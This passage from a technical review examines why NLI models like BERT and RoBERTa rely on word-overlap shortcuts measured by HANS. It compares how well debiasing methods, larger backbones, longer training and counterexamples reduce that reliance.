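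Longer pretraining on the same corpus raised HANS accuracy, with smaller gains each time the number of steps doubled. Accuracy was 58.6% after a quarter of the normal number of steps, 62.4% after half, 64.4% after the full number and 65.3% after twice as many. Adding BERT's second pretraining task, predicting whether two passages belong together, lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 60.5%. RoBERTa dropped this task and trained for longer, so both changes probably contributed to its higher score. However, none of the models pretrained on 100 million words exceeded 65.6%, well short of RoBERTa-base, so RoBERTa's larger corpus may also matter once training is long enough to use it.

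An encoder's depth and width seem to matter more than its number of stored parameters. ALBERT-base and BERT-mini both have about 11 million, but ALBERT-base scored 66.6% and BERT-mini 50.97% with the Hugging Face trainer. ALBERT-base has twelve layers, as many as BERT-base, and saves parameters by using the same weights in every layer. BERT-mini has only four layers, and its vectors are a third as long as ALBERT-base's.

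The results do not show that parameter sharing itself improves generalization, although Bhargava and colleagues conclude that ALBERT's sharing is effective. ALBERT-base beat BERT-base by 12.6 points with the Hugging Face trainer but by only 0.2 with the other trainer, and ALBERT-large scored below BERT-large with both. ALBERT also has a different pretraining task, so no pair of models in the table differs only in parameter sharing.

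### Three attempts that failed

Bhargava and colleagues tried three changes to the model, and none beat ordinary fine-tuning of the same backbone, although they had expected these to help too. They tested the changes with the Hugging Face trainer, mostly in single runs.

The first was HEX, a debiasing method that removes a simple model's information from the main model's output. The simple model sees little more than which words occur together. A classification layer produces one set of outputs, F_A, from both models and another, F_G, from the simple model alone. The training loss then uses

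F_L = (I − F_G(F_GᵀF_G + λI)⁻¹F_Gᵀ) F_A,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. This subtracts from F_A nearly everything that a linear combination of the columns of F_G can reproduce.

With HEX, BERT-base scored 50.58% on HANS and only 56.25% on MNLI, compared with 83.74% on MNLI with ordinary fine-tuning. Changing λ made little difference, and none of the fourteen values tried brought MNLI accuracy above 58%. Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal, who had used HEX on inference models in 2020, suggested that it performs poorly because it receives only BERT's final output, which may contain more information about the predicted label than about the input, leaving little to debias. Bhargava and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation, and also found the training unstable. Since the model hardly learned the inference task, its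 HANS score is weak evidence about debiasing in general.

The second was a Siamese network, in which separate encoders read the premise and the hypothesis and a small classifier compares their vectors. The encoders cannot match words across the two sentences, so the network might have learned to compare meanings, but HANS accuracy stayed between 50.7% and 52.8%, and MNLI accuracy fell to 60% or lower. With their own trainer, one of these networks reached 78.7% on MNLI but still only 52.5% on HANS.

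The third used adapters, small trainable layers inserted into a backbone whose own weights stay fixed, to protect the backbone's knowledge of language from the artifacts in MNLI. Adapters kept MNLI accuracy within about 1 point of ordinary fine-tuning but lowered HANS accuracy for every backbone, from 72.04% to 57.17% for BERT-large, from 73.11% to 57.21% for RoBERTa-base and from 79.95% to 75.93% for RoBERTa-large. Keeping the pretrained weights fixed was not enough to avoid the shortcut. However, each backbone was run only once, so only the two drops of 15 or 16 points are clearly larger than the usual variation between runs.

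Choosing the training examples worked better, but only on the stronger model. Bhargava and colleagues trained first on easy examples, then on ones the model had consistently got wrong or been unsure about. RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS when the hard examples made up about 25% of the data, but lost its HANS performance when the researchers added another 13%. They found no such subset for BERT-base.

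### Larger models and longer training

Bhargava and colleagues mention an anonymous 2021 manuscript, *Largely, right for better reasons*, that reached a similar conclusion about model size. The 2022 paper by Bandel and colleagues is probably the published version, since it covers the same subject and they did most of the work two years earlier. They fine-tuned each model six times on MNLI and reported median accuracy on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. The last column below averages the two halves.

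| Backbone | Epochs | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

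Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by subtracting accuracy on non-entailed pairs from accuracy on entailed pairs. Longer training shrinks this gap from 93.7 to 18.5 points for BERT-base but raises the average of the two accuracies by only about 2 points. BERT-base mostly learned to answer "entailment" less often, without learning when that answer is right. RoBERTa-base learned to reject most non-entailed pairs and still accepted 98% of entailed ones.

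RoBERTa-large gets nearly all of this part of HANS right. It scored only 77% to 82% on the whole test in the two earlier studies, so most of its remaining errors probably involve the subsequence and constituent heuristics.

Larger models also did better in reading comprehension. Bandel and colleagues had crowdworkers rewrite questions to share most of their words with a passage. The passages answer only about half of these questions. After one epoch, the small, base and large versions of ELECTRA recognised 31%, 54% and 71% of the unanswerable questions. Five more epochs added only about 1 point each.

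They conclude that larger models and longer fine-tuning provide much of the benefit of specialised debiasing methods, and that new methods should use such models as baselines. They disagree with Tu and colleagues, whom they read as reporting marginal gains, and describe their own gains as consistent and substantial. The RoBERTa results on HANS support this description, but their own PAWS results do not.

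Word overlap still affects the internal representations of much newer models. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to represent sentences as vectors. Each test item has an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but has a different meaning. A model passes if its representations of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to that of the distractor.

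The two sentence-vector models were nearly perfect when the distractor changed a named entity. They did much worse when it changed an attribute such as colour, or when it changed who did what to whom. Many HANS pairs make this second kind of change. Instruction tuning improved the later layers of Llama and Gemma, but many failures remained. The test compares vectors without fine-tuning on language inference, so a classifier built on the same models could still learn to ignore word overlap.

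## Why better pretraining helped: rare counterexamples and prior linguistic knowledge

Two explanations for the higher HANS scores of better-pretrained encoders appeared in 2020. Tu and colleagues argue that these encoders learn more from the few training examples that contradict the overlap shortcut. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, argue that long pretraining biases a model toward grammatical features over superficial ones before it is trained on any labelled data. If pretrained models need counterexamples, even the best of them will rely on shortcuts when a dataset contains no counterexamples.

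### Learning from a few hundred exceptions

Tu and colleagues counted 727 pairs in MNLI's training set that are not entailed although all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. That is about one training pair in 540. (McCoy and colleagues had found 261, probably because they matched words differently.)

To test whether models learn from such pairs, they sorted MNLI's non-entailed pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They then removed progressively more pairs from the top of the list and fine-tuned the models on what was left. As a control, they removed equal numbers of pairs at random. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more high-overlap pairs, while random removal left it unchanged. With 6.4% removed, most pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better.

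The 6.4% seems to be a share of the whole training set, which is about 25,000 pairs, or roughly a tenth of all non-entailed pairs. Only 727 pairs are strict counterexamples, so most of the removed pairs had high but incomplete overlap. The experiment therefore shows that the models need high-overlap, non-entailed pairs as a group, but not that the 727 strict counterexamples are enough by themselves.

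Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on QQP, a dataset of question pairs, together with several other sentence-pair datasets. This raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they removed 228 QQP pairs that contain the same words but are not paraphrases, about one pair in 1,600, accuracy fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Removing the 727 counterexamples from MNLI, one of the added datasets, made almost no difference. So a few hundred examples can account for most of a gain, but in this experiment they had to come from the task being tested. All these scores are below the 72% that a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

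About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI are of the lexical-overlap type, leaving just over a hundred for the subsequence and constituent heuristics together. The largest drop in errors on HANS from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base was also on lexical overlap. This fits the counterexample explanation, though the subsequence and constituent pairs may also be harder.

### Why some exceptions take longer to learn

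QQP has 247 counterexamples of the PAWS kind, yet better pretrained models hardly improved accuracy on PAWS. Tu and colleagues suspected that models need more examples to learn PAWS-like pairs, so they fine-tuned models on increasingly large samples from the HANS and PAWS test sets, up to 11,990 pairs. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly and reached only about 90% with the full sample.

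HANS is easy to learn in this way partly because its sentences come from so few templates. PAWS pairs are made by swapping words in real questions, such as "poor" and "rich" in "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?", so models have to detect a small change in a long sentence. Accuracy fell as the questions got longer and their parse trees deeper. A few hundred exceptions may therefore be enough for one pattern but far too few for another.

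Counterexamples also take more passes over the data to learn. When Tu and colleagues tracked BERT-base on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap, the training loss on them took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind levelled off around epoch 10, compared with epoch 5 for MNLI as a whole. The late gains barely change MNLI accuracy because the pairs are so rare. If full-overlap counterexamples are as rare in the held-out data as in training, going from 0% to 100% accuracy on them would add only 0.2 points.

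The loss function helps to explain the delay. Suppose a model uses only word overlap, and nine out of ten full-overlap pairs are entailed. If the model gives entailment the probability p, each entailed pair pushes the entailment score up by 1 − p, and each counterexample pushes it down by p. At p = 0.9, the nine entailed pairs push it up by 0.1 each and the one counterexample pushes it down by 0.9, so these effects cancel. To lower the loss further, the model has to use a feature that separates the counterexample from the other nine pairs. That feature could be word order, which would also work on HANS, or some accidental detail of the sentence, which would not. A backbone that already represents word order clearly is more likely to learn to use it.

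A model that has learned some exceptions to a shortcut can still use the shortcut when its confidence is low. Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI training examples on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base had low confidence and inserted stray characters into 30% of the content words. Accuracy on entailed pairs rose by 18 points for BERT and 12 for RoBERTa, while accuracy on contradictions fell by 29 and 8 points. This happened even though the insertions reduce word overlap, which might be expected to make a model that relies on overlap predict entailment less often. Deleting, swapping and replacing characters had similar effects. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the damage hides the subtler evidence against entailment, so the model relies on the remaining overlap.

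### Removing counterexamples from a second round of training

A later study seems to contradict the counterexample explanation. It builds on a debiasing method that Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues described in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2021). They trained a weak model that sees only which words each sentence contains, not their order, and collected the MNLI examples that it either never learned or learned and later got wrong. These 63,390 "forgettable" examples made up about 16% of the training set. They fine-tuned BERT-base on all of MNLI for three epochs, then on the forgettable examples alone for three more. HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, compared with 63.6% when the second round used the same number of random examples.

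In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) tested whether this gain came from HANS-like pairs among the forgettable examples. They repeated the second round after removing the non-entailed pairs with full overlap, and again after removing all non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap. The table shows average accuracies over three runs with the base-size models.

| Training | BERT, all of HANS | BERT, non-entailed pairs | RoBERTa, all of HANS | RoBERTa, non-entailed pairs |
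|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | 63.9 | 29.3 | 73.3 | 48.2 |
| MNLI, then forgettable examples | 73.8 | 55.9 | 78.9 | 69.7 |
| The same, minus 782 full-overlap pairs | 71.7 | 50.3 | 79.1 | 66.1 |
| The same, minus 6,350 pairs with at least 80% overlap | 72.3 | 51.1 | 78.4 | 60.8 |

Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the method's success does not come from counterexamples. In support of this, removing the 6,350 pairs lowered no overall score by more than about 2 points. Accuracy on the non-entailed half fell further, however. RoBERTa lost 9 points there, more than 40% of what the second round had added, and BERT lost about 5, roughly a fifth of its gain. RoBERTa's accuracy on the entailed half rose from 88.1% to 95.9%, which almost cancelled its loss in the overall score. The removed pairs therefore contributed to the improvement, though most of it remained without them.

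The two studies removed counterexamples at different stages, so their results do not really conflict. Every model in the table had already trained for three epochs on all of MNLI, including its counterexamples. The models that fell to near chance in Tu and colleagues' experiment were never trained on the removed pairs. A direct test of whether the forgettable method needs counterexamples would leave them out of both rounds of training.

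The second round may mainly correct a model's overconfidence. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that after ordinary fine-tuning, BERT's scores already separated many entailed HANS pairs from non-entailed ones, but only with a very high threshold for predicting entailment. After the second round, the normal threshold of 0.5 worked best. Many kinds of examples could produce this shift. Across all of MNLI, entailed pairs share more words than other pairs, but among the forgettable examples, non-entailed pairs share slightly more. Removing the most extreme cases leaves thousands of others that weaken the association between overlap and entailment.

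The forgettable examples did not work as a replacement for MNLI. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained BERT on them alone, it scored 68.2% on MNLI and 55.4% on HANS. Exceptions seem to help most after a model has learned the ordinary cases.

Longer fine-tuning helped less in Rajaee and colleagues' experiments than in earlier work. When they trained for 20 epochs instead of three, HANS accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 65.8% for BERT and fell from 73.3% to 73.0% for RoBERTa. Their three-epoch BERT already scored about as well as the BERT-base that Tu and colleagues trained for longer, so the benefit of extra epochs probably depends on the training program.

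### The reverse bias at low overlap

Models that predict entailment when word overlap is high may also predict non-entailment when it is low. Rajaee and colleagues tested this by running their MNLI-trained models on all of SNLI, grouped by the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. These are some of the resulting accuracies.

| Overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
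|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| Above 0 but under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

At low overlap, both models miss many entailed pairs but classify nearly all non-entailed pairs correctly. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias. In their tests, none of longer training, the forgettable method or product of experts reduced it. If these methods target overlap at all, they target high overlap. HANS contains no low-overlap pairs, so testing on it could not have revealed the problem.

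The better backbone reduced the gap between the two labels. Between 0 and 20% overlap, the gap was 41 points for BERT and 27 for RoBERTa. Some of this gap may come from the difficulty of the examples rather than a shortcut. In one entailed pair, the premise is "Several young people sit at a table playing poker" and the hypothesis describes youthful human beings gathered around a flat surface to play a card game. A model has to recognise several paraphrases at once to get this right, and better pretraining probably helps with that too.

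RoBERTa's 17.6% on full-overlap, non-entailed SNLI pairs is weak evidence that it still follows the overlap shortcut, because many of those pairs may be mislabelled. Rajaee and colleagues acknowledge that SNLI has noisy examples, especially among its exceptions. SNLI has only about 4 non-entailed pairs with full overlap for every 88 entailed ones. If annotators had mislabelled just one in fifty of the true entailments, nearly half of those 4 would be errors, and a model that judged them correctly would lose points. RoBERTa's 48.2% on the non-entailed half of HANS is the better estimate of its reliance on the shortcut, since the labels in HANS follow from its templates.

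### How much pretraining it takes to prefer grammar

Counterexamples tell a model that a shortcut fails, but not which rule to use in its place. Warstadt and colleagues studied what a model chooses when the training data fit two rules equally well. Their test, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), has 20 tasks, each of which pairs one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, sentences labelled 1 have a main verb in the "-ing" form and also contain the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 have neither property:

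- Label 1: "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase."
- Label 0: "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase."

The test sentences separate the two features. For example, "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" has the right kind of main verb but no "the". The score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic rule. It is 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic rule, −1 for one that always follows the surface rule, and 0 for one that favors neither.

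Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and added the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion. They also fine-tuned each model on every feature separately, to check that it could learn the feature when no other feature competed with it. Most models passed, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two of the linguistic features. The researchers excluded combinations that failed this check from their analysis.

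Models that had learned a linguistic feature did not necessarily rely on it. When the training data fit both a surface rule and a linguistic rule, all 12 smaller-data models mostly followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base fairly consistently preferred the linguistic rule, but it still often followed the surface rule. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with counterexamples to the surface rule.

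| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | the change was not complete even at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already partly at 0% |

In the task that set irregular past verbs against title case, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples among 10,000 training sentences, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The surface feature also mattered, since most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples but relied heavily on title case.

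The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words is less certain than the others. RoBERTa-base is a single model that another group trained with its own settings, and its data added news and web text to the kinds of text used to train the smaller models, encyclopedia articles and books. These problems do not affect the trend from 1 million to 1 billion words.

### Features that are easy to extract

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes predicting which rule a model will use from how easily it can extract the right feature compared with the shortcut. The work was motivated by BERT's results on HANS. Other researchers had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy, but the fine-tuned model did not use this information.

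They measured this by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who has the sentences. The labels go out in blocks, and a classifier trained on all earlier blocks predicts each new one:

MDL = sum over blocks of −log₂ (probability that the classifier gives to the block's true labels).

If a classifier learns the feature from a few examples, its later predictions are confident and correct, and the total is small. The relative extractability of the intended feature is then

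MDL(shortcut) / MDL(intended feature).

A value above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to extract than the shortcut.

They first tried this on a small recurrent network, without pretraining, that classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was whether the number 2 occurred. When the intended rule was equally simple (whether 1 occurred), the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. When the intended rule was whether the first and last numbers matched, the rule's MDL was about a thousand times the shortcut's, and the network failed even with a large share of counterexamples.

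To test pretrained models, Lovering and colleagues built 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, each with a different pair of features. In one, the intended rule is about where "ever" may appear, and the shortcut is the presence of a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, while "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is ungrammatical despite containing a negation word. They varied the share of counterexamples like the second sentence from 0 to 50% and recorded the lowest share at which the model was nearly perfect.

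The easier the intended feature was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the required share of counterexamples was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In some datasets where the intended feature was easier to extract, T5 learned the right rule without any counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues point out that they have not shown a causal link, since they did not change a feature's extractability and observe the effect.

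Studies of other networks also found a preference for easier features. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that models favour the feature that is easiest to decode before training, sometimes even when another feature predicts the label better. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), classifiers built on an already trained network relied on the easier of two features when both predicted the label well. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends Lovering and colleagues' finding to models trained by reinforcement learning.

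These results make the two explanations compatible. Pretraining makes grammatical features easier to extract, so a model needs fewer counterexamples before it uses them. MNLI's 727 counterexamples are 0.19% of its training set, a share at which the amount of pretraining determined which rule models learned on MSGS. The comparison is rough because judging entailment takes more than one grammatical feature. Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more pretraining to prefer such complex features than to prefer the ones they tested.

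### Where the explanations make different predictions

The two explanations make different predictions for a dataset with no counterexamples to the shortcut. If pretrained models improve only by learning from counterexamples, a stronger model will rely on the shortcut as much as a weak one. Reweighting and product of experts could only shift weight to examples where the shortcut gives no clear answer, so somebody would have to collect new data. If improvement depends instead on how easily a model can extract the intended feature, a strong enough model can learn the intended rule anyway, as T5 did on some of the grammar datasets. For word overlap in MNLI, the removal experiment favours the first prediction, at least for the encoders of 2020. RoBERTa-large's slight advantage is a weak sign that this could change with stronger models.

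More pretraining does not guarantee that a model will use the intended rule, though. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models prompts whose examples fit two rules. On MNLI, the base model tended to use shallow features such as word overlap, while an instruction-tuned version tended to use entailment, possibly because its extra training had included similar tasks.

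The predictions also differ when pretraining text shares the dataset's label bias, but it probably doesn't share the word-overlap bias. Rajaee and colleagues had BERT fill in "yes", "maybe" or "no" between premise and hypothesis without fine-tuning, and it scored 57.5% on the entailed half of HANS and 53.1% on the non-entailed half. After fine-tuning on very little data (32 examples, or 32 per label), it scored 98.3% and 3.3%. This suggests that the bias came from the labelled data, although BERT scored only 42% on MNLI without fine-tuning and may have known too little about the task to show any bias.

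A dataset of online comments could be different. Suppose that most comments mentioning a certain minority are labelled toxic, and that the web text used for pretraining also tends to mention this minority in hostile contexts. If the counterexample explanation is right, enough harmless comments about the minority will correct the model, and a better backbone will need fewer of them. If extractability matters, pretraining may have made the shortcut easier to extract along with the intended feature. Suppose more pretraining cuts the MDL of toxicity from 40 to 20 kilobits and that of the shortcut from 10 to 2. Relative extractability then falls from 0.25 to 0.10, and the better-pretrained model needs more counterexamples than the weaker one. Balancing the labels would remove the dataset's support for the shortcut, but the backbone would still contain the association.

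## 2020 to 2026: what debiasing adds on BERT and on RoBERTa

The papers that brought reweighting and product of experts to language inference used no backbone stronger than BERT. Measuring what these methods add to a stronger backbone requires applying the same method to both. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), the most detailed comparison of this kind, fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI, measured which shortcuts each model used, and then debiased both in the same ways.

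### How UNMASK finds shortcuts and tests whether a model uses them

UNMASK starts without a list of known artifacts. The language model GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair. One of these lines checks whether the number of words the two sentences share, divided by the length of the shorter sentence, exceeds 0.5.

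Ravuru and Srivastava used GPT-4o to generate 625 patterns, and 172 remained after they removed duplicates and faulty code. They then tested whether each pattern is associated with a label, using the odds ratio: the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For negation words in the hypothesis and the label contradiction, the odds ratio is 2.86. A pattern needed a statistically significant odds ratio of at least 1.5 in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. They kept the ten patterns with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision. Three are versions of word overlap and predict entailment, one is a hypothesis much longer than its premise and predicts neutral, and six involve negations or absolute words such as "always" and predict contradiction.

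A pattern in the data need not influence the model. To test for influence, GPT-4o rewrites a pair so that the line of code returns false while the correct label stays the same. In one pair, the premise allows that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis denies it with "neither", "nor" and "no one". The rewritten hypothesis denies it with "cannot" and "unknown". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without knowing the intended label, and GPT-4o tries again if the two disagree. The effect on the classifier is

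Δp = p(associated label, rewritten pair) − p(associated label, original pair).

Ravuru and Srivastava count a feature as used if Δp averages below −3 percentage points and the difference is significant at the 1% level.

By this test, BERT used nine of the ten features and RoBERTa used six, in all three runs of each. Removing word overlap had the largest effects, lowering the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points. The three features that only BERT used all predict contradiction from combinations of words, such as "and" or "but" in the premise with "never" or "always" in the hypothesis. RoBERTa still used the plain negation feature and all three versions of overlap. HANS tests only overlap, so RoBERTa's use of fewer features does not explain its higher score there.

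The verdicts on single features are also less certain than the counts suggest. The list of negation words omits "cannot", so an edit can pass the check and leave a negation in place, which could hide a model's reliance on it. A human reviewer also found that 5 of 50 rewritten inference pairs had drifted slightly from their original label. A classifier that detected the drift would rightly become less confident, and that could be mistaken for reliance on the removed feature. Most edits remove several features together, so Δp is an upper bound on what each contributes. The features that RoBERTa seemed not to use were tested on only 47 to 78 pairs each. Neither model used the feature with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, but that test had only 27 pairs, too few to detect a modest effect.

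### The same methods on two backbones

Ravuru and Srivastava's best method on HANS is a form of product of experts (PoE). The bias model sees only which features are present in a pair, and training gives extra weight to rare combinations of feature and label, such as high overlap without entailment. They compared it with plain PoE and four other methods:

- Balanced fine-tuning trains the whole model on a sample in which each combination of feature and label is equally common.
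- SCER penalises the model for encoding the shortcut along particular directions of its sentence vectors.
- JTT trains a second model with extra weight on whatever the first one got wrong.
- LEACE removes the directions that carry the features by projection.

Because RoBERTa starts closer to a perfect score, the table gives each gain both in points and as a share of the headroom:

share of headroom closed = (debiased score − ordinary score) / (100 − ordinary score).

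| Method | BERT-base, HANS | Gain | Share | RoBERTa-base, HANS | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.41 | – | – | 74.48 | – | – |
| Weighted PoE | 64.99 | 12.58 | 26% | 78.56 | 4.08 | 16% |
| PoE | 63.84 | 11.43 | 24% | 78.01 | 3.53 | 14% |
| SCER | 59.59 | 7.18 | 15% | 75.29 | 0.81 | 3% |
| JTT | 58.22 | 5.81 | 12% | 72.45 | −2.03 | −8% |
| LEACE | 57.34 | 4.93 | 10% | 71.57 | −2.91 | −11% |
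| Balanced fine-tuning | 56.84 | 4.43 | 9% | 76.73 | 2.25 | 9% |

All six debiasing methods gained fewer points on RoBERTa than on BERT, and two made RoBERTa worse. The best method's gain fell from 12.58 points to 4.08, or from 26% of the possible improvement to 16%. Each score averages only three runs. The drop in points is about three standard errors, but the drop in percentage is about 1.6 standard errors and could be chance.

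BERT's low starting score also makes the contrast look larger. Most groups got about 62% on HANS from BERT-base with ordinary fine-tuning, 10 points more than Ravuru and Srivastava did. They trained both models for up to five epochs but used larger batches for BERT, so their settings imply about 1,900 weight updates for BERT and 4,400 for RoBERTa. They also set BERT's learning rate to rise over the first 2,000 updates, so training would have ended before the rate reached its peak. HANS scores tend to rise late in training, so a longer run might have raised BERT's baseline and left less for debiasing to add.

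The non-entailed half of HANS shows where the shortcut survives. These are the scores before and after weighted PoE.

| Non-entailed pairs | BERT, ordinary | BERT, debiased | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5 | 55.5 | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Subsequence | 1.4 | 19.3 | 30.2 | 39.8 |
| Constituent | 5.3 | 34.7 | 40.7 | 55.2 |

Without debiasing, RoBERTa gets most lexical-overlap pairs right, but it still follows the shortcut on most subsequence and constituent pairs, getting only 30% and 41% right. The best debiasing method raises these scores to 40% and 55%, which is still far from solving either type. RoBERTa without debiasing does better than debiased BERT on all three types.

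Weighted PoE removed 33% of BERT's errors on the non-entailed half as a whole, but only 23% of RoBERTa's. On lexical overlap it removed 51% of BERT's errors and 50% of RoBERTa's, on constituent pairs 31% and 24%, and on subsequence pairs 18% and 14%. The method works worst on subsequence pairs with both models, and these make up a larger part of RoBERTa's errors than of BERT's. If it had removed the same share of each type of error on RoBERTa as on BERT, the overall figure would have been 28%. So about half of the drop comes from the mix of errors and half from the method doing less on the same type of pair.

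Results on negation are similar. Ravuru and Srivastava divided an MNLI development set into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. The hardest group is neutral pairs with a negation. At best, debiasing raised worst-group accuracy from 62.07% to 73.93% on BERT and from 71.26% to 77.01% on RoBERTa, which is 31% and 20% of the possible improvement. But this group has only 87 pairs, so RoBERTa's gain amounts to five more correct answers.

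### Cleaned data and self-debiasing

Two earlier papers also report the same method on several backbones. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, left the training loss alone and changed the data. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to write new inference pairs, kept those whose labels a RoBERTa-large classifier confirmed with high confidence, and then rejected pairs that would strengthen an artifact. To measure artifacts they compared how often a label occurs with a feature to the one third expected if the feature carried no information:

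z = (observed share of the label − 1/3) / √((1/3 × 2/3) / number of examples with the feature).

If 40% of the examples containing a word are entailed, z is 4.2 when the word occurs in 900 examples but only 1.3 when it occurs in 90. A weak association can therefore count as a serious artifact if the word is common enough. Wu and colleagues tracked single words, word pairs, sentence lengths, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. For each label, they listed the features with the highest z and rejected any generated pair that combined a listed feature with that label. They added about 360,000 of the surviving pairs to MNLI, nearly doubling its size.

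Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*, used a model's own lower layers to debias it. They had found that a classifier attached to a low layer does about as well as the top layer on question pairs where the overlap shortcut works, but much worse where it fails. During training, their method adds the fourth layer's sentence vector h₄ to the top layer's vector h before the final classification:

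probabilities = softmax(W(h₄ + h) + b).

Since W(h₄ + h) = Wh₄ + Wh, the fourth layer adds its own score for each label, much as the bias model does in PoE. The top layer therefore gains little by encoding what the fourth layer already supplies. At test time the classifier uses h alone. The researchers train the fourth layer to predict the label with a separate loss, and they block the top layer's loss from changing the fourth layer through the added connection.

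The table shows the HANS results from the three studies. For Wu and colleagues, it uses the only version of their cleaned MNLI that they tested on every backbone. BERT reached 67.69% with another version.

| Study | Backbone | Ordinary | Debiased | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravuru and Srivastava | BERT-base | 52.41 | 64.99 | 12.6 | 26% |
| | RoBERTa-base | 74.48 | 78.56 | 4.1 | 16% |
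| Wu and colleagues | BERT-base | 54.36 | 62.57 | 8.2 | 18% |
| | RoBERTa-base | 71.17 | 76.15 | 5.0 | 17% |
| | RoBERTa-large | 75.74 | 78.65 | 2.9 | 12% |
| | ALBERT-xxlarge | 76.32 | 79.05 | 2.7 | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues | BERT-base | 62.3 | 72.6 | 10.3 | 27% |
| | RoBERTa-base | 73.5 | 78.1 | 4.6 | 17% |

In each study, debiasing adds fewer points on every stronger backbone than on BERT-base. The share of the headroom that it closes falls clearly in two of the studies, but with cleaned data it hardly falls between BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. The gain on RoBERTa-large is uncertain because it is less than two standard errors over five runs, and ALBERT-xxlarge had only one run.

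In Wu and colleagues' results, RoBERTa-base trained on cleaned data scored 76.15% on HANS, about the same as RoBERTa-large trained on the original MNLI. Someone who has the compute for the larger model can therefore get about the same HANS score without generating data, and better accuracy on the hard part of MNLI (85.4% against 83.1%).

Cleaned data has almost no benefit for the largest models on that hard part, the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. BERT-base gained 2.6 points, RoBERTa-base 1.4 and RoBERTa-large 0.25, while ALBERT-xxlarge lost 0.02. On the hard part of SNLI, the same four models gained 2.5, 1.7, 1.5 and 1.2 points. Whether debiasing still helps a strong model can therefore depend on the dataset, even when the datasets have the same kind of artifact.

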